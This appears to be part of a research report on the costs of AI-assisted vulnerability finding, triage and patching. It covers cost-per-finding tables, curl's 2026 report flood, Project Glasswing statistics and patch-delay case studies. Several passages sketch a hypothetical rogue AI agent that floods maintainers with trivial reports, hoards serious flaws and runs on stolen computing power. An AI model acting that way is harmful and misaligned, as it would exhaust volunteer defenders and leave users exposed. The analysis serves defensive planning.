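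| Cost | Assumed work | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | 112 reports | $10,000 |
| Validation | 112 reports, 1 hour each | $16,800 |
| Impact | 22 flaws, 2 hours each | $6,600 |
| Remediation | 22 flaws, 4 hours each | $13,200 |
| Triage and release | 22 flaws, 3 hours each | $9,900 |
| Total | | $56,500 |

The result is about $2,570 per accepted finding, and it would still be about $2,110 if the model were free. The share of genuine reports matters more, because the defender pays to generate and validate every report but pays for the other work only on real flaws. If half the reports were genuine, each accepted finding would cost about $1,830. If about one in twenty were genuine, as at curl in 2025, each would cost about $6,140.

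An attacker can deliberately lower that share by submitting false reports. If someone added 1,000 false reports to the 112, validating them would cost another $150,000 and raise the cost per accepted finding to about $9,390, without any more flaws being repaired.

The time maintainers spend also depends on who does the work. They spend 310 hours on these 22 flaws, or about 14 hours per fix, if they receive raw reports, but 66 hours, or three per fix, if whoever ran the search does everything up to and including the patch. Pesoli and colleagues argue for the second arrangement, which an honest finder can agree to but an attacker won't, and recommend judging such projects by accepted fixes per maintainer-hour.

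### Search costs in 2026

The contest systems ran mostly on 2025 models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini. The most useful newer figures are for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. According to Anthropic, the flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it.

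The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed, and Anthropic paid for a thousand. Pesoli and colleagues therefore use the cost of the whole search, which was under $20,000 and also produced "several dozen" other findings. Taking "several dozen" to mean 24 to 48, they calculate an upper limit of $417 to $833 per finding.

For comparison, the contest teams spent about $5,000 for each distinct flaw they found, planted or not. The cost per flaw has probably fallen, but the size of the drop is uncertain. The contest figure includes much duplicated work, while the Mythos figure leaves out the hours people spent checking, and some of the Mythos findings may be minor or unrelated to security. The Mythos figure roughly matches the $455 for generation in the Firefox example, so human work would remain the larger part of the cost even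 at the new prices.

Mozilla's experience also suggests that searching for bugs is only part of the cost. Pesoli and colleagues report that Mythos Preview identified 271 bugs for a single release, Firefox 150, and that Mozilla rated 180 of them highly severe. To make use of them, Mozilla connected the model to its existing fuzzing tools and systems for removing duplicates, tracking bugs, testing patches and preparing releases. Mozilla has not published the cost of this work. A smaller project would first have to build many of these systems, and that expense would be part of its *F*.

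The most detailed prices for repair alone come from Huang and colleagues' June 2026 benchmark of smart contracts. They asked agents to patch 94 contracts that thieves had already robbed, then tested each patch by replaying the original theft and past legitimate transactions. A successful patch had to block the theft and allow the legitimate transactions. The table shows four of the ten combinations of agent and model they tested, and its last column divides the cost of an attempt by the success rate.

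| Agent and model | Cost per attempt | Stops the theft | Also allows legitimate use | Cost per working patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | $2.31 | 47.9% | 23.4% | $9.90 |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | $4.92 | 46.8% | 21.3% | $23 |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek V4 Pro | $0.59 | 54.0% | 7.4% | $8 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | $21.86 | 98.9% | 1.1% | about $2,050 |

The Gemini agent stopped nearly every theft, but in all but one case it also blocked legitimate use. Of these four, DeepSeek's model produced the cheapest working patches, but it failed about twelve times for each success. Here the replayed transactions catch the failures automatically, so the low price is somewhat useful. A project without such a test would need people to identify the working patches, and would probably do better with GPT-5.5.

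### What attackers pay

Attackers' costs have fallen as well. Pesoli and colleagues report that Anthropic spent about $4,000 on several hundred attempts to have Claude Opus 4.6 turn known Firefox flaws into working exploits. Two attempts succeeded, at a cost of about $2,000 per exploit, in a test environment that lacked some of the browser's protections. Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, which produced 181 working exploits. Anthropic's account of the comparison doesn't give the cost of the second experiment, but even if it was ten times that of the first, each exploit would have cost about $220.

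Harder targets still cost more. *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (Axios, 2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that Mythos generated a set of Windows exploits, which give an intruder greater control over a machine, for about $15,700, or roughly $2,000 each. Mythos also built eight working exploits from 18 Firefox security patches. A patch can therefore help attackers until all users have installed it.

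The Firefox example's $2,570 per accepted finding is about 1.3 times the cost of a $2,000 exploit, and the contest's $8,300 per patched flaw is about four times. These cost-exchange ratios are very rough because the figures come from different programs and the attacker's figure excludes human labour. A rogue agent might also pay much less than Anthropic's list price if it ran on stolen computing power. Still, a defender with several times the attacker's budget could afford either ratio.

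Smart contracts allow a closer comparison because Huang and colleagues measured the cost of both the attack and the patch for the same kind of incident. The GPT-5.5 agent spent $2.39 per case on exploits and took, on average, 44% of what the original thief had taken. At that rate, a complete theft would cost about $5.50, while a working patch cost $9.90, or 1.8 times as much. For Opus 4.7, the ratio is about 2.2. The researchers told the agent which function was faulty in both tasks, so neither figure includes the cost of finding it. In the full collection, 388 of the 541 contracts can't be patched at all because their design doesn't let owners replace the code.

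These attack prices may be too low. In *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) tested agents on 22 thefts that took place after every tested model was released, so no model could have learned about them in training. The best agent detected 65% of the flaws, but none of 110 attempts to exploit them made a profit. Huang and colleagues' cases go back to 2020, and their agents had hints that Peng and colleagues withheld. However, Peng and colleagues ran their tests in February and March 2026, and newer models may do better.

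An attacker who has to search for a victim pays for many contracts that turn out to be sound. If a search costs *c* per contract, a share *p* of contracts has an exploitable flaw, and the searcher collects a share *k* of the money at risk, the search breaks even when the average flaw is worth:

*V* = *c* / (*kp*)

A thief keeps the full value of a flaw, so *k* is 1. A bounty hunter paid 10% of that value has a *k* of 0.1 and needs flaws worth ten times as much to break even. The break-even points in *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation* show the same tenfold gap, at $6,000 for attackers and $60,000 for defenders. Xiao and colleagues' blind search cost $1.22 per contract and found two flaws in 2,849 contracts, so a thief would break even at about $1,740 per flaw and a bounty hunter at about $17,400. The two flaws were worth about $1,850 each, so a thief would have made a small profit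 and a bounty hunter would have lost most of what the search cost.

The contract's owner is in a much better position than the bounty hunter, because the owner stands to lose the whole amount and *k* is again 1. The owner can also run a suspected exploit in a simulator, as Xiao and colleagues did, and call in a person only if it works. If the later human work costs $1,350 per flaw, as in the Firefox example, the owner breaks even at about $3,090. Much of the defender's disadvantage in these calculations therefore comes from leaving the search to bounty hunters, and owners could remove that part by paying for searches before deploying a contract.

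All of these attackers want money or access. An agent that only wanted to exhaust a defender could send false reports for almost nothing, so it would have little reason to pay $2,000 for a real exploit that costs the defender a few thousand dollars to respond to.

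## Can automated triage absorb a flood of reports and alerts?

Since 2025, people using language models have sent open-source projects far more vulnerability reports than before, and small teams of experts have had to answer each one. This has tested whether volume alone can exhaust defenders, although no maintainer who has described the flood calls it a deliberate attempt to do so. Most of the reports curl received in 2025 were false, but since spring 2026 most have described a real problem, and filtering helps much less with those.

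### How curl's problem changed

In one week of December 2025, curl received twelve reports through HackerOne, the platform that handled its bug bounty, and confirmed none of them. Stenberg (2025) wrote in *Daniel's week* of 20 December that he felt he had done nothing but deal with reports that week. Nine more arrived the following week, and one was genuine. *Daniel's week* of 27 December notes that some of the others took a substantial amount of time to debunk, and mentions a report 736 lines long.

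The curl project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026, as Stenberg (2026) announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, and moved from HackerOne to GitHub. Reports became less frequent for a while, though some were still fabricated. In March the project returned to HackerOne without the bounty, and the reports were much better. When someone asked what the project had done to improve them, Stenberg, who posts as bagder, replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed".

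Better reports meant more work. In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that 15 to 16% of reports were confirmed as vulnerabilities, about the same share as before the AI reports began, but that reports were arriving at roughly twice the 2025 rate. By late May, more than one report was arriving each day. For a genuine flaw, someone had to verify the claim, judge its importance, write a patch, find out when the bug had entered the code and write a public advisory, while corresponding with the reporter. In *The pressure*, Stenberg (2026) described spending almost all his days on this work and said that his wife had voiced concern about his hours for the first time. In June he apologised to curl's mailing list because the security reports had kept him from reviewing other people's changes.

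Filtering would not have solved his problem. At mid-2025 rates, the team received roughly one real vulnerability every ten weeks. At seven reports a week, 15% of them genuine, it would receive about one a week, so even a perfect filter would have left it with roughly ten times as many vulnerabilities to handle as the year before. The actual number was higher. By mid-November the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, or nearly two a week, some of them from scans it had agreed to.

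Each report also takes longer to assess. In the October slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) gives a range of hours to days per issue and notes that better reports take more time, though the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed the flaw. A fabricated report may fail the first check, but to assess a report about a real bug, the reader has to understand the code and decide whether anyone could exploit the bug to do harm.

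In the latest figures, from November, Stenberg says in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that about 43% of the year's vulnerability reports described an ordinary bug with no security impact. Together with April's 15%, that leaves roughly 42% in neither group, presumably including many duplicates and complaints about documented behaviour. He says fabricated reports have been "practically gone" since spring, although one arrived in August and the project banned its sender.

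### The same flood elsewhere

OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic, received about nine security reports and enquiries a month in 2025 and now gets as many as 70. According to an account from the project in Infosecurity Magazine, a little over 400 reports arrived in twelve months and 43 led to published vulnerabilities. The other nine in ten each took about as much expert attention, and sometimes more, because showing that a reported bug can't be exploited is often harder than confirming that it can.

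Reports to the Linux kernel's security list rose from two or three a week to between five and ten a day in about two years. Willy Tarreau, whose account Willison (2026) reproduced in April, said most of the new reports were correct, but the team had to bring in more maintainers and had begun to see duplicates every day. By May, Linus Torvalds was calling the list "almost entirely unmanageable" and blaming different people for finding the same things with the same tools, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*.

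TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem* reports that Google also saw a sharp rise in invalid and irrelevant submissions to its open-source reward programme. After this, Google stopped accepting submissions on 1 October 2026, and it will reassess the programme in early 2027. So false reports had not disappeared everywhere. Google was still offering money and curl was not, which suggests that ending the bounty may have helped curl more than Stenberg acknowledged in his reply.

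### What a triage service would do

At curl, people do the triage. Stenberg, in *Scrutinize our assessments*, explains that a maintainer gives every report of a possible vulnerability the label ASSESS, which the team later replaces with NONE, LOW or MEDIUM. An automated service would break the same work into steps:

1. Deduplicate. The service compares the new report with earlier ones. Wording is a poor guide, because a language model can describe one flaw in many ways, so it compares the faulty function and the crash that results. If a fix for the earlier report exists, the service can apply it and rerun the new report's proof of concept. If that no longer works, the two reports probably describe the same flaw.
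2. Reproduce. The service builds the affected version on an isolated machine, runs the proof of concept and records what happens. It also checks whether the documentation already describes the behaviour. A failure to reproduce does not prove the report false, since the flaw may appear only on another operating system, and curl runs on more than 110.
3. Rate severity. The service works out what an attacker would need to control, how likely those conditions are and what the attacker would gain.
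4. Route. The report goes to whoever should handle it. Since 26 October 2026, curl has wanted reports of LOW and MEDIUM flaws in its public issue tracker and those of HIGH and CRITICAL ones in private. A service that sent a serious flaw to the public tracker would be telling attackers about it before a fix existed.
5. Escalate. The service passes to a person anything that might be serious and anything it could not settle within its budget. It should also pass on a random sample of the reports it rejected, because otherwise nobody would learn how often it rejects a real flaw.

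Deduplication and reproduction are mostly mechanical, at least when a report comes with a proof of concept, as GitHub now requires. On the Linux list, where several people report the same discovery, deduplication alone might save a lot of time. HackerOne advises its customers to combine AI triage with human oversight, and an IBM executive wants AI to filter out duplicates and bogus reports and to rate severity. Both companies have an interest in the matter, and their recommendations don't show how often AI triage would be wrong.

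### Real bugs, wrong labels

Scans of curl by AI companies and researchers give some idea of the errors automated triage is likely to make. In two of them, the AI tool reported a list of vulnerabilities and curl's maintainers checked every item. The tools were judging their own findings, which is in some ways easier than judging a stranger's report, but both tasks require judging severity.

| Scan | Vulnerabilities claimed | Confirmed | Ordinary bugs | Neither |
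|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos, May 2026 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Anthropic's OSS Scanner, November 2026 | 45 | 5 | 36 | 4 |

Of the 50 items, 43 (86%) described a real problem in the code, but the maintainers judged only six (12%) to be vulnerabilities. The tools detected problems far more reliably than they identified which ones were vulnerabilities. The gap is partly due to curl having recently raised its requirements for a LOW severity rating. Almost all the items also come from a single scan. Still, a triage service with the same weakness would escalate nearly every bug it reproduced.

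Tools have become much better at the other half of the task. In October 2025, curl finished working through 809 potential issues from two earlier AI scanners, ZeroPath and Aisle, and about 15% were real problems (Stenberg, *Daniel's week*, 17 October 2025). Those scanners may have used a lower threshold for reporting, so the rise from 15% to 86% probably overstates the improvement.

These figures limit how much work automated triage can save. A hundred reports at curl's 2026 rates would include 15 vulnerabilities, 43 ordinary bugs and 42 that are neither. A service that removed all 42 but couldn't tell bugs from vulnerabilities would still leave people 58 reports to assess, more than half. If it could also rate severity reliably, it could send the bugs to the ordinary queue and leave only 15, nearly a sevenfold reduction. With the reports of 2025, the same service would have achieved a twentyfold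 reduction, so the possible saving has shrunk as the reports have improved.

Overrating a bug wastes hours, but rejecting a serious flaw could do much more harm, and the scans provide little evidence on how often that would happen. One scan may have missed such a flaw. The Mythos report of May covered curl's code for HTTP/2, a protocol for web traffic, and found no memory-safety flaws anywhere. On 15 September, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a memory-safety flaw in that code, found with the company's newer scanner. Under rare conditions, the flaw let a malicious server run code on a machine uploading a file to it. Stenberg called it one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in a long time, and the project rated it HIGH, its first such rating since 2023. The team confirmed the report within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. If the flaw was already in the code in May, the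 earlier scan missed it.

### Alerts from a defender's own systems

A security operations centre is a team that watches an organisation's computers for signs of intrusion. Its alerts come from its own monitoring software, and a triage service would handle them in much the same order: group those with a common cause, check the logs to see what happened, rate the danger and pass on the unresolved cases. Grouping is often easy, since a thousand failed logins from one machine can become a single case. Working out what happened is harder, because an alert usually comes with no demonstration to rerun and the service has to reconstruct the event from whatever the logs recorded. Real intrusions are also rare among alerts, so even an accurate service will raise many false alarms.

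For these reasons, curl's error rates do not apply to alerts, but the earlier calculation about escalation does. An AI assistant that halves the time analysts need for each case only doubles what an attacker has to spend to overload them, whereas cutting the escalation rate to a tenth raises it tenfold. A figure for time saved is therefore of little use by itself. A study of alert triage would need to report the share of alerts escalated and the share of real intrusions missed, since a service can always escalate fewer alerts if it is allowed to miss more intrusions.

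A team can face the same kind of flood when it scans its own software. Stenberg's October slides quote an estimate by Contrast Security, a vendor, for an AI scan of an application with 1.8 million lines of code. The scan cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, reviewing them would cost $128,000 in engineers' time, about 400 times the price of the scan. Even if a triage service correctly settled 90% of the findings for free, reviewing the rest would still cost about 40 times as much as the scan. The estimate assumes that a team reviews every finding, which few teams would do, and Contrast Security has a commercial reason to make other people's scans look expensive.

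### When the reports are true

The measures that gave curl some relief in 2026 had little to do with automation. The project refused vulnerability reports for all of July, and the maintainers felt better within days and went back to reviewing features and improving documentation (Stenberg, 2026, *What the bliss taught us*). The team had feared a flood of reports when the form reopened on 3 August. The first arrived after half an hour, but only seven came that week, and one of them was a real vulnerability of low severity (Stenberg, 2026, *Daniel's week*, 8 August).

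Reports did not really slow in July at the other projects whose security teams Stenberg belongs to, so there was no general drop in reports. Some of the people curl turned away may have lost interest or gone elsewhere, but a rogue agent would not have to do either. It could save its reports until the form reopened and meanwhile exploit any flaw that honest researchers had no way to report. If a report like Tong's had arrived on 1 July, it would have waited more than a month unless a paying support customer raised it.

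In October the project began to handle minor flaws in public so that outsiders could help to assess them. Stenberg acknowledges that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit them, and that it can only spread the work over more people, not reduce the work per report. The project has also become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability. It can't ignore all the minor ones, because a reporter can appeal to the organisation that oversees CVEs, the public identifiers for known vulnerabilities. One reporter did so over a bug that arose only with a hostname beginning with a dot, which the internet's naming system doesn't allow. Curl had fixed the bug in December 2025. The overseers asked the project for its reasons in February, May and June before agreeing that it was not a vulnerability.

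An agent could exploit this to waste the team's time. Stenberg says that AI models now find strange combinations of curl's options that cause unexpected behavior but that nobody is likely to use, and that the number of such combinations is almost infinite. A report about one of them would be new, accurate and reproducible, so it would pass every check except the severity rating, where the tools have done worst. The agent could send thousands of these reports and keep any serious flaw for itself. There are probably enough trivial flaws, unlike serious ones, to occupy a small team indefinitely.

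One partial defence is to scan the code before anyone else does. Stenberg thinks that outsiders would probably have found and reported the 45 items from November separately if the project had not asked for the scan. Instead they came from one source, with programs to reproduce them and often a suggested patch. This made triage easier, and he could spread the items over several days to spare the team. But 41 described real problems, most of the fixes still took human effort, and eleven items remained open when he wrote about the scan two weeks later. He now wonders whether to stay in the programme, because the findings were so trivial. Leaving would save the team a good deal of work, but Tong had used the same scanner to find the year's most serious flaw.

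## Why does a finished patch take so long to protect anyone?

A patch protects a machine only once the machine is running it. Before that, people have to confirm the flaw, report it, write and review the fix, release it, package it for each operating system, test it and install it. Usually several organisations share this work and none of them is in charge. A flaw in the Linux kernel, CVE-2026-98432, went through all these stages in the autumn of 2026.

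The kernel is the core of the operating system on many of the world's servers. While setting up certain internet connections, the kernel could free memory that another processor was still reading, and an attacker could use this to take over a server without logging in. Xinyang Ge of Anthropic reported the flaw. The fix changed only four lines of code, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026).

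| Stage | What happened | Who usually pays | Has AI made it cheaper? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | Claude wrote a working exploit | Finder | Yes, but people still check most findings |
| Disclosure | Anthropic told the kernel developers | Finder and maintainers | Not much |
| Patch design | Four changed lines | Maintainers | Yes, but many automated patches are wrong |
| Review and release | Public fix on 5 October | Maintainers | Not much |
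| Packaging | Red Hat's kernels ready on 1 November | Distributors | For some ordinary programs |
| Testing | Ubuntu still testing in early November | Distributors and large users | Not much |
| Installation | New kernel and a restart | Users | Not much |

Most servers run a kernel supplied by a distributor, such as Red Hat or Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu. Distributors support old versions for years and have to adapt, or backport, each fix to them. IT-Administrator's *Kernel-Lücke* reports that Red Hat had patched kernels available on 1 November, 27 days after the fix became public. At Canonical, at least two senior members of the kernel team must approve a patch, according to Ubuntu's *About kernel stable release updates (SRU)*. The company then tests the new kernel on more than 2,000 servers and devices. Canonical offered the fix to anyone willing to install it before those tests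 finished, according to Ubuntu's *Fixes available in -proposed pocket for CVE-2026-98432*. By late November, TecAdmin's *CVE-2026-98432* listed finished kernels for Ubuntu as well.

The security researcher Marcus Hutchins found about 2.1 million servers that accepted the type of connection Anthropic's exploit used. He also saw what looked like attackers scanning for the flaw before Red Hat or Ubuntu had finished their patches, though nobody had reported a successful attack. If updating and restarting each server took one minute of somebody's attention, all of them would take 35,000 hours. Large operators automate much of this work, but the servers' owners have to do the rest, even though they had no part in finding or fixing the flaw.

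### What Project Glasswing measured

In April 2026, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its Mythos Preview model so they can find flaws before attackers do. Anthropic has also used the model to scan over 1,000 open-source projects. Its 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports 23,019 candidate flaws, 6,202 of which the model rated high or critical. People had assessed 1,752 of these and found 90.6% valid, though only 62.4% were as serious as the model had estimated. Anthropic had reported 530 high or critical flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them.

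Anthropic gave three explanations for the low number of patches. Most reports were still within the 90 days that its policy normally allows before it publishes a flaw, so more patches would follow. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic was probably undercounting patches. And maintainers were so overloaded that some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. High and critical flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but this average presumably leaves out flaws that were still unpatched.

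Later figures cover all severities, so the right baseline is the one Coopersmith (2026) quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* in May. Anthropic (2026) last updated the dashboard on 2 November.

| All severities | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

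The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the number without one tripled. Between the two dates, reported flaws grew by about 21 a day and patches by about three. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the existing backlog. They won't need to patch all of it, because some of the 3,225 reports that Anthropic sent without an independent check will be false or trivial.

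The 90-day period no longer explains much of the delay, because it ended by 20 August for everything reported by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches were for those reports, about 60% of the reports would still have no patch. Some of these may be duplicates or have unannounced fixes, but overload is now the most likely main cause.

The security company VulnCheck is harsher in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It counts only 217 fixes, because it relies on the entries that Anthropic's public ledger marks as fixed. It also notes that entries marked as duplicates rose from two to 1,670 in two months, and takes this as a sign that other people are finding and fixing the flaws first. That seems to be wrong, because Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines these duplicates as flaws that Anthropic itself had recorded twice. Still, Anthropic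 had already reported many of them, so some maintainers probably read about the same flaw more than once.

Anthropic's own reviewers can't keep up either. They and the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates by November. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, connects this shortage of reviewers to the launch of OSS Scanner, the service that sent curl its 45 findings. OSS Scanner shifts the work of confirming findings from the finder to the maintainers who use it.

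### Firms that repair their own code

The May update also reports that in the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, a tool that scans a company's code and proposes fixes, its customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. That is about 700 a week, compared with about 23 a week for the open-source flaws between May and November.

Anthropic attributes most of the difference to the fact that these firms were fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and on a disclosure process between strangers. A firm doesn't have to persuade an outsider that a flaw is real or agree on a publication date, and it can take engineers off other work to review the patch. If it also runs the software, it can decide when to install the fix. The comparison is still rough, because Anthropic doesn't give the number of firms, the severity of the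 flaws or the share of patches that reached working systems.

Microsoft's output suggests that paid staff can keep fixing flaws at a high rate. Hackaday reports that Microsoft fixed nearly 1,100 vulnerabilities in November 2026 and more than 5,100 in the year to date, up from an average of around 100 a month in 2025. But customers still have to install the updates.

### A public fix is also a set of instructions

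An attacker can compare the code before and after a patch to find the flaw it fixed. The defender has already done the searching, so the attacker only has to write an exploit. Anyone could read the kernel fix for nearly four weeks before Red Hat's customers could install it. In tests, Mythos Preview has already built exploits from Firefox patches, and criminals now appear to be doing something similar. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports that Google found at least one operation that no longer needs a human to turn a new patch into a working attack. A rogue agent could presumably do the same.

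The usual protection is an embargo, in which the finder, the maintainers and the distributors keep a flaw secret until the fix is ready. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that embargoes are less useful now that AI agents can build exploits from clues that leak in public. Even without such agents, the research firm Calif had two flaws leak early within about a month, one in PHP and one in Java. Oracle released the Java fix the same afternoon, but Hackaday points out that users have to replace Java everywhere it is installed, including inside every container image (a packaged copy of a program with everything it needs to run).

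Secrecy also fails when someone else finds the same flaw. The developers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote machines, have seen this happen several times with flaws found by AI. They now plan to release fixes more often instead of collecting them into larger updates. This shortens the wait for a fix but gives users more updates to install.

A user who installs every update on the first day can remain vulnerable, because some projects fix a flaw in their main line of development but never backport the fix to the version people install. Roi Nisimi of Orca Security scans for these missing backports, and in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) he says that his scans have turned up thousands of results. The maintainers usually knew that the flaw was a security problem, and the public record of the change often cites the advisory, so an attacker can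 search for it. Nisimi blames manual work, because only the maintainers know which versions they still support and small teams often neglect the automation. Defenders can run the same search, and a bounded service that compared the two versions after every security fix would probably cost little.

Attackers have so far used very few of the flaws available to them. About 95,000 CVEs appeared in 2026 up to mid-November, and around 200 of them were added to the US government's list of flaws known to be exploited. Defenders can therefore postpone most updates if they can identify the urgent ones. Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* gives an example from the security vendor Tuskira, in which a critical flaw seems to affect 1,200 servers but only three turn out to be both exposed and unprotected. This works less well against an attacker that can produce exploits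 cheaply, because it could target the flaws that defenders had postponed fixing.

### Faster releases and shared repairs

Canonical has tried to shorten the distributor's part of the delay. In September 2026 it moved to a two-week release cycle for kernels. Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026) quotes its aim of offering a safe workaround, where one exists, within 24 to 48 hours of a flaw's disclosure. Each new kernel spends its second week in stress tests on thousands of machines, and the cycles overlap so that one kernel enters testing every week. For CVE-2026-98432, the whole process took longer than two weeks. Canonical considered updates the only appropriate remedy for that flaw, while Red Hat published a temporary firewall rule.

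For programs other than the kernel, Canonical has built Surge, a group of AI agents with separate, limited tasks. Several models each write a backport, a panel of other models judges the results, and engineers handle the cases where the panel can't agree. Ubuntu's *New Edge archive offers opt-in AI-driven security remediation and backports* says the company has "a high level of confidence" in Surge, but Canonical still won't put Surge's patches into stable releases without human validation. Subscribers can choose to install the patches earlier and take over the testing themselves.

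Canonical's repair rate had already risen before Surge became available, from roughly 1,400 fixes a quarter in early 2025 to about 3,100 by mid-2026. But It's FOSS's *Canonical is Now Shipping AI-Written Security Patches to Ubuntu Pro Users* also reports Canonical's statement that October 2026 alone brought almost as many CVEs as all of 2025. That would be nearly twelve times 2025's monthly average, while the team's output of fixes had only a little more than doubled. One month may be unusual, but Canonical expects another tenfold increase in 2027.

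The US government's response is Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for vulnerability reports that the White House (2026) announced in July. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reports that it is based in the Treasury and was already operating at launch. Anyone can report a flaw through a platform run with Carnegie Mellon University, and Cybersecurity Dive reports a strong focus on open-source software. A central register could spare maintainers many duplicate reports, but it doesn't itself review or install patches. At the end of July, K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) noted that the administration had not yet explained how it would set priorities or keep submissions confidential.

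Companies have formed at least five coalitions of their own, which Infosecurity Magazine compares. IBM and Red Hat have committed $5 billion and 20,000 engineers to Lightwell, which repairs the exact versions of open-source packages that its customers use. Athena, led by the software company Chainguard, gives members privately patched versions before a flaw becomes public. The Linux Foundation's Akrites is setting up a shared response team for maintainers. Of these three, only Athena has reported a large result. Its leader claimed in July that it had "processed" over 40,000 vulnerabilities, but he didn't say how many of them had a patch or how many members had installed one.

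### What more money would buy

OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel in October cost about $1.2 million. It used an unreleased model, which produced 948 working exploits that give an ordinary user full control of a machine. In the Firefox example, each real flaw needed nine hours of human work after validation. If each kernel exploit uses a different flaw and each flaw takes as long to repair, fixing them all would take about 8,500 hours and cost about $1.3 million at $150 an hour, roughly the price of the search. But to finish in ten days, the time the scan took, the kernel project would need more than a hundred extra people who know the code well enough to review changes. During the scan, other contributors patched a little over a hundred flaws of this kind.

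Microsoft's figures suggest that organisations can pay for more review, but the spending takes effect only as fast as they can hire and train reviewers. Spending helps less in volunteer projects, where an outside engineer can write a patch but a maintainer still has to accept it. Lightwell and Athena can partly avoid this wait by giving customers their own repaired versions, while everyone else waits for the public fix.

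Installing patches limits how quickly a defender can protect systems more than how many flaws it can fix. One update can contain a thousand patches and still need only one restart, so the cost per patch falls as more are included. The delay is harder to reduce because more machines let Canonical test more kernels at once, but a week-long stress test still takes a week. Tuskira estimates that companies commonly spend two to six weeks testing an ordinary patch, and that three to five months pass between the private report of a flaw and an installed fix. Tuskira sells security products and calls this a structural estimate, so the range is only a rough guide.

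A defender can shorten the wait by testing less, but then more faulty updates will reach working systems. An attacker could also stop a defender from combining fixes into large updates by publishing serious flaws one at a time, so each needs its own emergency release and restart. In November, the US government gave federal agencies three days to patch an OpenSSH flaw that attackers were already exploiting. An organisation can meet such a deadline occasionally, but probably not every week.

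## Is checking cheaper than generating?

At nearly every stage so far, the defender has had to check something, such as a stranger's report, a machine-written patch or an alert. The hope of a low *r* rests largely on the idea that checking an answer takes less work than producing it. Factoring is a best case for this idea. To find two whole numbers above one that multiply to 8,633, a person with no better method divides by each prime in turn and succeeds at the twenty-fourth, 89. Anyone told that the answer is 89 × 97 can check it with a single multiplication. The gap widens as the numbers grow, and much of the internet's encryption depends on it. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives the example of two thousand-digit primes, which are practically impossible to recover from their product but take a split second to check.

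The pair 89 and 97 is a certificate, a piece of evidence that makes a claim easy to check. Computer scientists use certificates to define a class of yes-or-no questions called NP. A question is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a program can check quickly. Here "short" and "quickly" mean that the certificate's length and the checking time grow no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Most computer scientists believe that some questions in NP can't be answered quickly, though nobody has proved it. The definition doesn't require certificates for "no" answers. For example, a completed grid proves that a very large sudoku has a solution, but as far as anyone knows there is no equally short proof that a grid has none.

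A proof of concept works like a certificate, because if running it crashes the program, the flaw exists. "This program is safe" is a claim about every input the program could receive, so no single run can establish it. According to *The verification asymmetry* (Saghir, 2026), attack and defence differ in the same way, since one example can show an attacker that a flaw exists, but no number of examples can show a defender that it has caught every threat.

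Rice's theorem shows that no program can decide correctly, for every program, whether that program's behaviour has a particular property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program would ever erase a disk. For any program X, someone could write a second program that runs X in a sealed simulation and erases the disk only if X finishes. Checking the second program would then reveal whether X ever finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can work that out for every X. Because the theorem rules out only a checker that is right about every program, a defender can still prove that a particular simple program is safe, or refuse to run whatever it can't analyse.

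### Wei, Wentworth and the right to refuse

The AI researcher Jason Wei writes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that tasks that are easier to check than to do are almost everywhere, but he gives exceptions. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it, and Wei cites Brandolini's law, that refuting nonsense takes ten times as much energy as producing it. That would be a cost-exchange ratio of ten, well below curl's range of 90 to 720.

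Wei also points out that preparation can make checking cheaper. Reading code to check that it is correct is tedious, but anyone with a good set of tests can judge a new version quickly. For a defender, the tests are part of the fixed cost *F* and lower *r* for every later check.

According to his "verifier's law", the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. This helps attackers too. Saghir notes that an exploit either works or fails, so a model in training gets immediate and reliable feedback. A triage service that wrongly reports "all clear" may get no correction for months. Defenders can train against their own attacking agent, since they can record what it did, but they then learn to catch only the attacks that agent can produce.

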